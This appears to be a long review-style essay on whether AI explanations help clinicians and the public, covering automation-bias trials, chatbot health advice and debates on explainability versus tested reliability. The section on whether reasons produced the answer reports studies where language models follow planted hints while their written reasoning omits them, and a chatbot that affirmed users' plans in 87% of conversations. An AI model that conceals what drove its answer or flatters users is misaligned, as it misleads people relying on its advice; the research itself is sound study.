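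In one study, 116 clinicians sorted images into melanomas and harmless moles, first alone, then with an AI's diagnoses, and then with its diagnoses and explanations. They were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that a person gets right. They scored 66.2% alone (63.8 to 68.7), 72.3% with the AI's diagnoses (70.2 to 74.3) and 73.2% with explanations as well (71.0 to 75.3). The diagnoses clearly helped, but adding the explanations made no statistically significant difference (P = 0.34).

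But the explanations did raise clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% (9 to 16) and their trust in the system by about 18% (14 to 22), compared with seeing the system's diagnoses alone. Clinicians also agreed with the system a little more often, including when it was wrong. Agreement with wrong diagnoses went from 63.0% to 67.9%, a rise of 4.8 points with an interval from −1.2 to 10.9. This evidence is too weak to show that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong diagnoses, but it gives no sign that explanations protected against them.

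During the final phase, the system also displayed its level of certainty. Clinicians' average trust score was almost the same when certainty was high (6.95) as when it was low (6.96), although low certainty should have been a useful warning.

All the clinicians went through the phases in the same order, and no comparison group did the last phase without explanations, so some of the rise in trust could have come from getting used to the system. Clinicians with more experience of examining magnified skin images tended to gain slightly more from the explanations (a correlation of only 0.2). The group that did best with diagnoses alone, and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added, said they rarely did such examinations. This fits Grimm's view that a sense of understanding is only as reliable as the background knowledge behind it.

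*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI. Highlighting the image regions that influenced the AI improved clinicians' impressions more often than it clearly affected their decisions. Several studies linked explanations based on similar past cases or named medical concepts with better decisions as well as better impressions. The melanoma system used named concepts but didn't improve accuracy, so the type of explanation alone doesn't determine whether decisions improve. The reviewers call this literature "methodologically fragile".

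### Written reasoning from a language model

A language model can give a doctor several paragraphs of argument, which might be easier to check than a coloured patch. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* picture quiz, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

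The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group (24 people) had no AI advice. The other three groups received GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation (24), a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each (30), or step-by-step reasoning that ended in a diagnosis (23). The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes. The main outcome was each radiologist's share of correct diagnoses.

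| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the top item | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Written reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

(Most of the last two columns give a range because the researchers counted cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately.)

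Radiologists who saw written reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw a bare diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list (3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The radiologists who saw it were much less likely to follow wrong advice than those who saw the list, but those who saw a bare diagnosis were just as good at rejecting wrong advice.

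Written reasoning seems to help doctors more than a bare diagnosis mostly when the advice is right. Some of this advantage came from GPT-4 itself, which got one more case right out of 20 when it wrote out its reasoning. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, average accuracy was 89.6% with a bare diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with written reasoning, and the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. As they point out, this excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference. In another analysis, which kept every case and adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with written reasoning as with a bare diagnosis.

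Another result makes it doubtful that the radiologists were checking the arguments closely. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis by faulty reasoning, they followed it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was sound. A radiologist who already recognises the disease will give the right answer however bad the model's reasoning is, but these figures give no sign that faulty reasoning made the radiologists less likely to follow the advice.

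The failure of the list is surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. In three of the seven cases where the top diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop looking for others. The radiologists rated all the formats as similarly helpful, so their ratings gave no reason to avoid the list.

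The finding about wrong advice is based on little data. GPT-4's written reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis in only four cases, which 23 people saw. GPT-4 also made mistakes on partly different cases in each format, and some mistakes are harder to spot than others. GPT-4 was already an old model when the paper appeared. The researchers report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who had its help.

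### Training doctors and warning them

If explanations don't reliably expose the AI's errors, doctors may need to learn to expect them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, describes a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.

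Half the physicians received the six recommendations unmodified, and the other half received them with deliberate errors in three of them. Three physicians who didn't know the group assignments graded the answers, giving credit for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7). Their top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered the main score by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. According to NEJM Clinician, only about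 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

The training didn't make these physicians immune to flawed advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. Each group had only 22 people. *Trust or Verify*, the trial's registered protocol, lists an enrolment of 50, six more than the results cover. The experimenters varied whether the advice was right but not whether it came with an explanation, so the trial measures how much harm bad advice does but can't show whether explanations add to it.

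*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy with 72 AI-trained physicians. The set-up was similar, with six written cases and optional recommendations, but this time the recommendations came from ChatGPT-5.1 and everyone received deliberate errors in three cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light, both based on the average of three language models from different families.

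The group with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016) on a similar expert-graded measure of diagnostic reasoning. Neither cue explains how ChatGPT reached its answer. The traffic light mainly helps a physician decide which answers to check again.

This is also a preprint, and the interval includes effects too small to matter much. Physicians in the treated group got both cues together, so the result can't show whether the benchmark figure added anything to the effect of the traffic light. The overall score combines cases with sound and flawed advice, so some of the gain could have come from physicians accepting good advice more readily when they saw a green light. Perhaps the biggest weakness is that the experimenters planted the errors. Three other language models may be quite good at spotting a planted error but much worse at spotting one that ChatGPT makes by itself,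 if they tend to make the same mistake.

### Why some explanations help and others don't

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested a reason for results like these in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they would gain by checking. On this view, overreliance is partly a choice, and an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes the answer easier to check.

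In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when the mazes were hard, but not when they were easy. Explanations helped less when they were difficult to read, and people relied less on the AI's wrong answers when they could earn more money for right ones.

Someone might need a minute to solve a large maze, but if the AI draws its route, she can check in a few seconds whether the line runs through a wall. The drawing saves no time on a tiny maze, which she could solve just as quickly herself. If the AI instead wrote a paragraph on why the left exit was a sensible choice, she would have one more reason to agree, but she would still have to solve the maze to know whether the AI was right.

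Like that paragraph, Jabbour's heatmaps did not make the advice easier to check. To find out whether the biased model was wrong about pneumonia, a clinician still had to read the X-ray and weigh the laboratory results, as she would have done without the heatmap. The heatmap only gave her the extra task of working out why it highlighted bones.

The melanoma explanations look much easier to check, since a dermatologist can glance at the outlined spot and see whether it has white lines. One likely reason they didn't help is that this check often gives the same result whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. An easy check reduces overreliance only if it tends to fail when the advice is wrong. But the white lines may really be there on a harmless mole. And if the system classifies a melanoma as harmless because it missed a feature, the explanation can't show that feature, so the dermatologist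 has to search the whole lesion again.

By this standard, written reasoning should be useful to a radiologist when it includes claims she can compare with the image, such as the location of a mass. It should be much less useful when it consists of textbook facts that fit the diagnosis. In the radiology trial, every wrong diagnosis that came with written reasoning had a faulty explanation, yet the radiologists who read these explanations caught no more of the errors than the group given no reasoning. A traffic light reduces the work of checking in another way, because a doctor who doesn't have time to check six recommendations may well have time to check the two marked red.

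Even an easy check doesn't help if people skip it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos addressed this problem with cognitive forcing functions, an idea from medicine. These are steps that interrupt quick, automatic judgement, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis becomes final. In their experiment, 199 people chose ingredients to swap in pictured meals to cut the carbohydrates. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, some saw it only if they asked, and some had to wait for it.

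These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more. The participants weren't doctors, and they were making decisions about lunch rather than patients. Still, a hospital that chooses software by asking staff what they like would probably reject the designs that best prevent overreliance.

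### Advice before or after the doctor's own judgement

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement. They deferred particularly strongly when a language model's explanation came first. But asking doctors to decide first can also make the advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which early suggestions made physicians more accurate and late ones barely helped.

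The two findings are compatible if doctors simply yield more to early advice, which helps them when it is right and harms them when it is wrong. In that case the better order depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose that doctors who see the advice first follow 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, while doctors who decide first follow 80% and 30%. (These figures are invented, and the example assumes that rejecting a wrong answer always leads to the right one.)

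| | AI right in 50% of cases | AI right in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 65% correct | 87.5% correct |
| Own judgement first | 75% correct | 79.5% correct |

With these figures, doctors get the same number of diagnoses right in either order when the AI is right 75% of the time. If the AI is more accurate than that, a hospital that wants as many correct diagnoses as possible would show doctors the advice first, even though they then miss more of the AI's mistakes. But if the doctor is there to catch the AI's mistakes, the hospital should have her decide first, however accurate the AI is.

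### What a written case leaves out

For the same arithmetical reason, trial results don't transfer directly to a hospital. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians biased predictions in half of the AI cases, and the Pakistani experimenters planted errors in half of the recommendations. Each participant saw few cases, so the researchers needed a high error rate to measure any effect. A tool that a hospital bought would hopefully be wrong much less often, so a design that lowers clinicians' accuracy in such a trial could raise it on a ward.

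Correcting for the error rate wouldn't be enough, though, because people may behave differently when errors are rare. A doctor who has seen a tool get 200 scans right in a row may check the next one less carefully than one who has seen two strange recommendations in the past half hour. If so, the trials make doctors look more vigilant than they are at work.

Other differences between the trials and medical practice could make errors either more or less likely. In an editorial on Jabbour's study, which AuntMinnie quotes, Rohan Khera and colleagues warned that time pressure would probably make errors from automation bias worse. The radiologists in Spitzer's trial had no time limit. But doctors in practice, unlike trial participants, can examine the patient again, order another scan or ask a colleague who trusts the tool less. Having a patient to worry about may also make doctors more careful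 than they would be when filling in a web survey.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a mock intensive care unit. They examined a mannequin, and an experimenter playing the bedside nurse asked them what fluids and drugs to give over the next hour. Such a simulation includes some of the distractions and physical evidence that a written case leaves out, although physicians still know that no patient can die.

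Accuracy scores also count mistakes equally, however harmful they are. Missing a melanoma and sending someone for an unnecessary biopsy each count as one error, but the missed melanoma could kill the patient. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess the harm from wrong decisions or how the effects of AI help change over time.

A 75-minute trial can't show how a doctor will review AI advice after a year, and her habits could change a great deal in that time. She might learn that a tool is poor at old scans or small bleeds and start checking those cases more closely, or she might stop checking altogether because nothing has gone wrong that she knows of. Keeping a human in the loop depends on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, but the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality cautions that they don't always do so.

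## Advice from chatbots to the general public

Suppose the man with the headache had stayed at home and asked a chatbot whether he needed a doctor. Nobody would have read the answer before he acted on it, and the chatbot would have written its own explanation. It might have replied that mild headaches after a bump are common and given three sensible reasons to rest. He would have had no scan to check this against and probably no similar cases to compare with his own.

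*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots for patients, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider.

### How often people follow the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, with a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. The trial also varied GPT-4o's instructions and whether it could see a participant's personal details. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked all participants whether they had followed its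 advice.

Among people who had discussed a personal problem with the chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby. Giving the chatbot access to personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. The researchers had told participants that the advice came from a language model and that they should treat it with caution.

In a trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% reported following it. The researchers conclude that users don't adjust their reliance to the stakes, but the data don't quite show that users are careless. High stakes are a reason to check advice more thoroughly, and someone who checks good advice should usually end up following it. To show that people don't check, the trial would have needed to include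 bad advice, but it had almost none. Only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter caught them.

Following the advice didn't clearly do people much good. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice reported larger gains in well-being than those who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. Perhaps people who were ready to change something in their lives were more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

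The 75.6% figure is also self-reported, and it doesn't show that the chatbot changed people's behaviour. If a woman already plans to apply for a new job and a chatbot tells her that applying is a good idea, she can apply and honestly report that she followed its advice.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour directly, using a newer model. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample of 572 includes the participants who served as advisers.

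People rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers (by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure). But the amounts they gave did not differ to a statistically significant degree, averaging £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 when they decided alone. The evidence for no effect was only weak to moderate, so the chatbot may still have had a modest influence.

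Maier and colleagues think the chatbot accommodated the views of the people it was advising, which may explain why it didn't have a larger effect. In the chat logs, it affirmed what the person was planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never challenged a plan outright. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, its suggested donations averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

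If a chatbot mostly recommends what people already want to do, they can often follow its advice even though it has very little influence on them. However, a decision about a donation has no correct answer and requires few facts. The man with the headache doesn't know whether he is in danger, so he may have no firm plan for the chatbot's advice to match.

### Medical advice

Whether a person should follow a chatbot's advice depends on how often it is wrong. *CARE-Bench* cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues that tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool, on written cases with known right answers. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and care that was too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

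*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) disputes what the 51.6% figure shows. It reports that six leading models, given the released prompts word for word, made recommendations in the acceptable range 81.8% of the time. ChatGPT Health scored 80.0% on the same 60 reference cases. The 51.6% combines results from 16 variants of each case. On the reference versions alone, the tool underestimated one of the four emergencies. That is less alarming than half, but four cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

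In the same paper, when the cases were described in free text, the models were right 84.7% of the time if the description included objective data, but only 72.6% of the time if it gave symptoms alone. With objective data, the models recommended too much care more often than too little (76 cases to 34), but with symptoms alone, too little care was slightly more common (103 to 94). People at home usually have only symptoms to report, so accuracy averaged over all cases is probably too optimistic for them.

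Written cases also leave out the user, who has to know what to mention and then find the instruction in the reply. When a user writes only "I feel dizzy", *CARE-Bench* recommends that the chatbot ask for the missing facts and add a brief safety warning. A long answer that mixes self-care tips, emergency warnings and further questions may contain the right advice but make it hard to find. *CARE-Bench* also cites a 2006 report in which 36% of adults had basic or below-basic health literacy.

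### Whether the reasons produced the answer

A chatbot usually gives reasons with its reply, but they show the user why it gave that answer only if they are faithful, not merely plausible. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness as a separate quality, since either kind of explanation may or may not help people make better decisions.

Researchers usually can't tell whether reasons are faithful just by reading them, so they change the question and see what happens. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight models, whose files developers release for others to run. The experiment had four steps:

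1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as that a Stanford professor believes it is C.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to C. The hint is the only thing that has changed, so it very probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

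If the reasoning gives scientific grounds for C but doesn't mention the professor, it leaves out what changed the answer. Someone who didn't know about the experiment could still think every sentence sounded right.

Young used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. The rate was 53.9% when the hint was a professor's opinion and 35.5% when the hint was that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

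These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young reports that Chen and colleagues, who developed this set of hints at Anthropic in 2025, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, possibly because the hints were more explicit, the model had changed, or the criteria for acknowledging a hint were looser. When Young scored the same cases with a different automatic classifier, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor's opinion rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. The experiments show that models sometimes leave out what changed their answers, but don't reliably measure how often.

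The figures above also cover the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which a chatbot's users may never read. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the hint, the words appeared only in the reasoning, and in 0.5% they appeared only in the answer. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B followed hints in 819 cases, and none of its answers contained any of the words. A keyword search misses paraphrases, but paraphrasing alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

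*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models from 2025 on 100 medical exam questions. Without hints, each model got at least 86% right. When the researchers added a hint stating that a wrong option was correct, ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of the cases with a wrong hint, while the other two models' explanations almost never did.

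A patient's own guess can act as a hint. If the man writes "I think it's just a tension headache", the chatbot may agree because he suggested it, but give medical reasons for agreeing. He would think he had a second opinion when the reply partly repeated his own. Afolabi's figures probably overstate how often this happens, because a flat statement of the correct answer is a stronger hint than a worried person's guess.

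Information that a user didn't put in the question can also influence a chatbot's answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models clues to a user's preferences, such as political leanings. Every model was less likely to state that it was tailoring its answer when it had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails or browsing history, than when it had a plain summary. This matters for personalised advice, which people in the UK trial followed slightly more often.

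*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues against the hint test that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider an argument for C that it would otherwise have missed, and the model might then choose C because of that argument. The written reasoning would be incomplete but true. This is a fair objection to calling every omission a fabrication, but the patient would still want to know that the chatbot might have answered differently if he hadn't shared his guess.

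*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning with naturally worded questions, including biases that the models never mentioned. The evidence therefore doesn't come only from planted hints, which may be too artificial to show much about ordinary use. Models that reason at length before answering did better but still sometimes gave unfaithful reasoning.

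An explanation that doesn't reflect how a chatbot arrived at its advice can still contain accurate medical information. If the chatbot says that repeated vomiting after a head injury is a danger sign, the user can look that up. But the user can't use the explanation to work out what would have changed the advice. They could learn more about that by starting a new conversation and describing their symptoms without guessing at the cause.

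### Arguments and evidence

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an experiment on whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some participants saw advice from ChatGPT with an argument, and others saw it without one. The advice moved people's judgements in both cases, which suggests that its influence did not depend on the reasons given.

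Bad reasons, however, seem to put people off. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied the quality of the reasons an AI gave for moral advice. People rarely adopted the badly justified advice. The two results are consistent if people don't insist on an argument but notice when they get a poor one. That would protect them against a chatbot that argues badly, but much less against one that gives good-sounding reasons for a wrong answer.

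In *Show me the evidence* (ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, 2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues compared written explanations with the evidence behind them. The 208 online participants had no expertise in fact-checking. Each saw eight claims, along with an AI's verdict of true or false on each claim and its certainty as a percentage. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third no real explanation. Everyone could open the two documents that the AI had used. For each claim, participants had up to five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

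Participants named the evidence as the most useful source of information, whether or not the AI was right, was certain or gave an explanation. They used the evidence less often when they had a written explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient. They tended to use the AI's explanations if they trusted it more and the documents if they trusted it less.

This is encouraging, because a document is more likely to contradict the AI's verdict than an explanation from the same model is. But the fact that participants said the evidence was useful doesn't show that it helped them reject wrong verdicts. The people who trusted the AI most, and so most needed a check, were the ones who relied on its explanations.

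The documents were also unusually easy to reach, one click away in the same window. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the answers included links, yet opened at least one link only 22–28% of the time. The links may have worked mainly by looking credible. If so, a chatbot that cites respectable sources could gain people's trust even when the sources don't support what it says.

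In a pilot, several of Warren's participants read the evidence so closely that they ignored the AI, and the researchers redesigned the task to prevent this. For a user at home, though, relying on the evidence instead of the AI might be the best outcome. Someone deciding whether to seek help after a head injury could find the answer on a hospital's page without having to understand the chatbot, but there is no such page for questions like whether to leave a partner.

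### Can a user give informed acceptance?

Informed acceptance would be the counterpart of informed consent for someone who acts on advice on their own. It means that a competent adult follows the advice voluntarily and understands what matters to the choice. Unlike informed consent, it doesn't give anyone else permission to act. A surgeon needs a patient's valid consent because operating without it would wrong the patient, but a chatbot's user carries out the advice himself. He needs nobody's permission to go to bed instead of to hospital, however little he has understood.

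Adults take advice from friends, diet books and strangers on the internet without anyone testing their understanding first, which is part of the case for respecting their choice to follow a chatbot's advice. They may also have no better adviser. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes research by Taha Choukhmane, who found that following AI advice would bring people's saving, spending and investing closer to the recommendations of standard economic models. The advice had weaknesses, such as adjusting spending poorly after a change in income, but someone who can't afford a financial adviser may reasonably prefer imperfect advice to none. A rule that let people act on advice only if they could explain it would most restrict those with the least education.

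People can still judge a chatbot's advice for themselves. They tend to reject badly justified advice, and they check the evidence when an explanation seems inadequate. In the donation experiment, they liked the chatbot's advice a great deal, but it didn't clearly change what they gave.

The opposing argument is that fluent explanations can mislead people about what they are accepting. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that users may mistake polished style for reliability, because language models state fabrications as confidently as facts. A friend who knows little about a subject usually hesitates, and her listener may remember how her earlier advice turned out. A chatbot's style gives fewer such signs. Ibrahim and colleagues also worry about an illusion of universal competence. Someone who has had excellent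 help with a cover letter may expect equally good help with a drug dose.

Asking for more explanation may not help, because a user who keeps asking "why?" may come to overrate his grasp of the topic, like the students who got their explanations from a chatbot. Agreement adds to the problem. An adviser that repeats users' opinions gives them no independent check on those opinions, yet people in the donation study rated an adviser as less manipulative the more it seemed to agree with them.

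People still have the right to act on the advice, but what they understood about it affects whether a company can point to their acceptance when it turns out badly. Someone who knew that the chatbot misses some bleeds and decided to wait anyway has knowingly taken a risk, while someone who thought its confident tone meant it had ruled out a bleed didn't know he was taking one. Respect for adult choice is therefore a good reason to let people ask chatbots for advice, but a poor reason to leave them with a wrong idea of how reliable it is.

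### What disclosure would have to convey

Chatbots usually carry a notice that they are AI and can make mistakes. Participants in the UK trial received a similar warning, and three-quarters of those who discussed a personal problem still reported following the advice. Because everyone got the warning, the trial can't show what they would have done without it. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) gives more direct evidence, from an experiment with an older language model. People followed AI-written advice that encouraged dishonesty as readily as similar advice from humans, and telling them that an algorithm had written it did not curb its influence.

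A label like this identifies the adviser but doesn't help people decide when to doubt it. They would need to know how often it is wrong on questions like theirs, and a single accuracy figure can't tell them that. Suppose that 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a headache after a fall and 20 of them have a dangerous bleed. The chatbot misses a quarter of the bleeds and sends a fifth of the others to hospital unnecessarily. (These figures are invented.)

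| | Dangerous bleed | No dangerous bleed |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice: go to hospital** | 15 | 196 |
| **Advice: stay at home** | 5 | 784 |

The company could truthfully advertise that its advice to stay at home is right in 784 cases out of 789, or more than 99%, while a critic could truthfully say that it misses one bleed in four. The user needs to know how far the advice should reassure him. His risk was 2% before he asked and is about 0.6% after advice to stay at home, a reduction of more than two-thirds. He may still want to see a doctor, since a missed bleed could kill him and an unnecessary trip would take up an evening.

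Such figures would apply to him only if they came from tests in which ordinary people described their own symptoms. The figure was 84.7% for cases with objective data and 72.6% for cases without it, which shows how misleading a figure from better-informed cases could be.

He would also need to know what the answer depended on. If the chatbot drew on his guess, his stored profile or an earlier conversation, a useful notice next to the answer would tell him. The developer would have to generate that notice from a record of the system's inputs, because the hint experiments show that the model may leave such things out of its own account. Even that record would show only what was available to the model, not how much each item affected the answer. Comparing answers with and without his guess would give a better indication of how much the guess mattered.

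The notice should also state that the written reasons may not describe how the chatbot reached its answer, and link to a source he can check. Most important for someone at home alone, it should list what would make the advice wrong for him, such as vomiting, growing confusion or the use of blood thinners, and explain what to do if any of these apply.

Even a perfect notice only provides information, and a user may skip it. This hardly matters for low-stakes advice. But before advising someone to wait with a possible emergency, a chatbot could ask him which changes would make him call for help. If he answers "if I start being sick or get confused", he understands something that could save his life, even if he has no idea how a language model works. If he answers "you said it was fine", the chatbot should explain the danger signs again or tell him to phone a medical helpline.

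## Relying on a tested track record instead of an explanation

Suppose the emergency doctor's tool reported a probable bleed without colouring any part of the scan or giving reasons, but the hospital could show her that it had caught 95 of every 100 bleeds in a large trial. Some philosophers and doctors think this record would give her a better reason to act than the coloured region did. She already trusts the laboratory's blood results without knowing how the analyser works.

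The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* examined 34 publications on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable and found no consensus or trend over time. It treats the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Alex John London as the leading figures in the debate. Floridi wants explicability to become a fifth principle of medical ethics for AI, alongside autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. London thinks accuracy matters more than explicability.

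### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

London's 2019 argument starts with what doctors already do. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they have given lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although nobody is sure why it works. Evidence that patients got better justified these prescriptions.

Convincing explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, reasoning that removing more tissue would leave less cancer to come back, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. Researchers stopped the trial early because those people were developing cancer and dying more often than the control group.

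London thinks an explanation deserves trust when the relevant causes are well understood. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they know almost all of those causes. Doctors know far fewer of the causes at work in medicine. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though each presumably had a plausible theory behind it. London argues that where causal knowledge is this patchy, testing whether something works gives better evidence than explaining why it should.

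The review also compares unexplained AI results to some medical diagnoses. Doctors call a disease idiopathic when they don't know its cause, and they make a diagnosis of exclusion by ruling out everything else. They treat patients based on both kinds of diagnosis, so an unexplained AI result may be less new than it seems.

These comparisons refute the claim that doctors may never act on what they can't explain, but they are a weaker guide to how far a track record can be trusted. A tablet is chemically the same in every hospital, whereas an AI tool's output also depends on the local scanners and on how staff fill in records. A doctor who writes "idiopathic" is also admitting that the cause is unknown, while a score of 91% includes no such admission.

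London concludes that regulators should limit each system to the tasks it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. London also says that developers should run trials against usual care and measure outcomes that matter to patients, and that hospitals should keep auditing the system afterwards.

### What makes a system reliable

The most developed theory behind this position began with computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, ask how scientists can be justified in believing the results. They draw on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Goldman used the example of an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine raises the chance that the next cup will be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine doesn't.

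Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

1. Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its mathematical model correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
2. Robustness analysis, which checks whether models built in different ways give the same result. One team compared two quite different simulations of an epidemic in Italy.
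3. A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
4. Expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic.

Unlike Goldman, they also require a scientist who relies on a test to be able to give reasons for thinking that the test itself is reliable. So under this theory somebody still has to understand the testing, but not how the machine works inside.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine, using the example of an opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that explanations can't replace a tested track record as grounds for trust, because the program that draws a heatmap is another algorithm, and a doctor who can't follow the first can't follow the second any better. This is a good reason to test explanations before trusting them, but hardly a reason to do without them,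 and Durán and Jongsma accept transparency as one more indicator of reliability.

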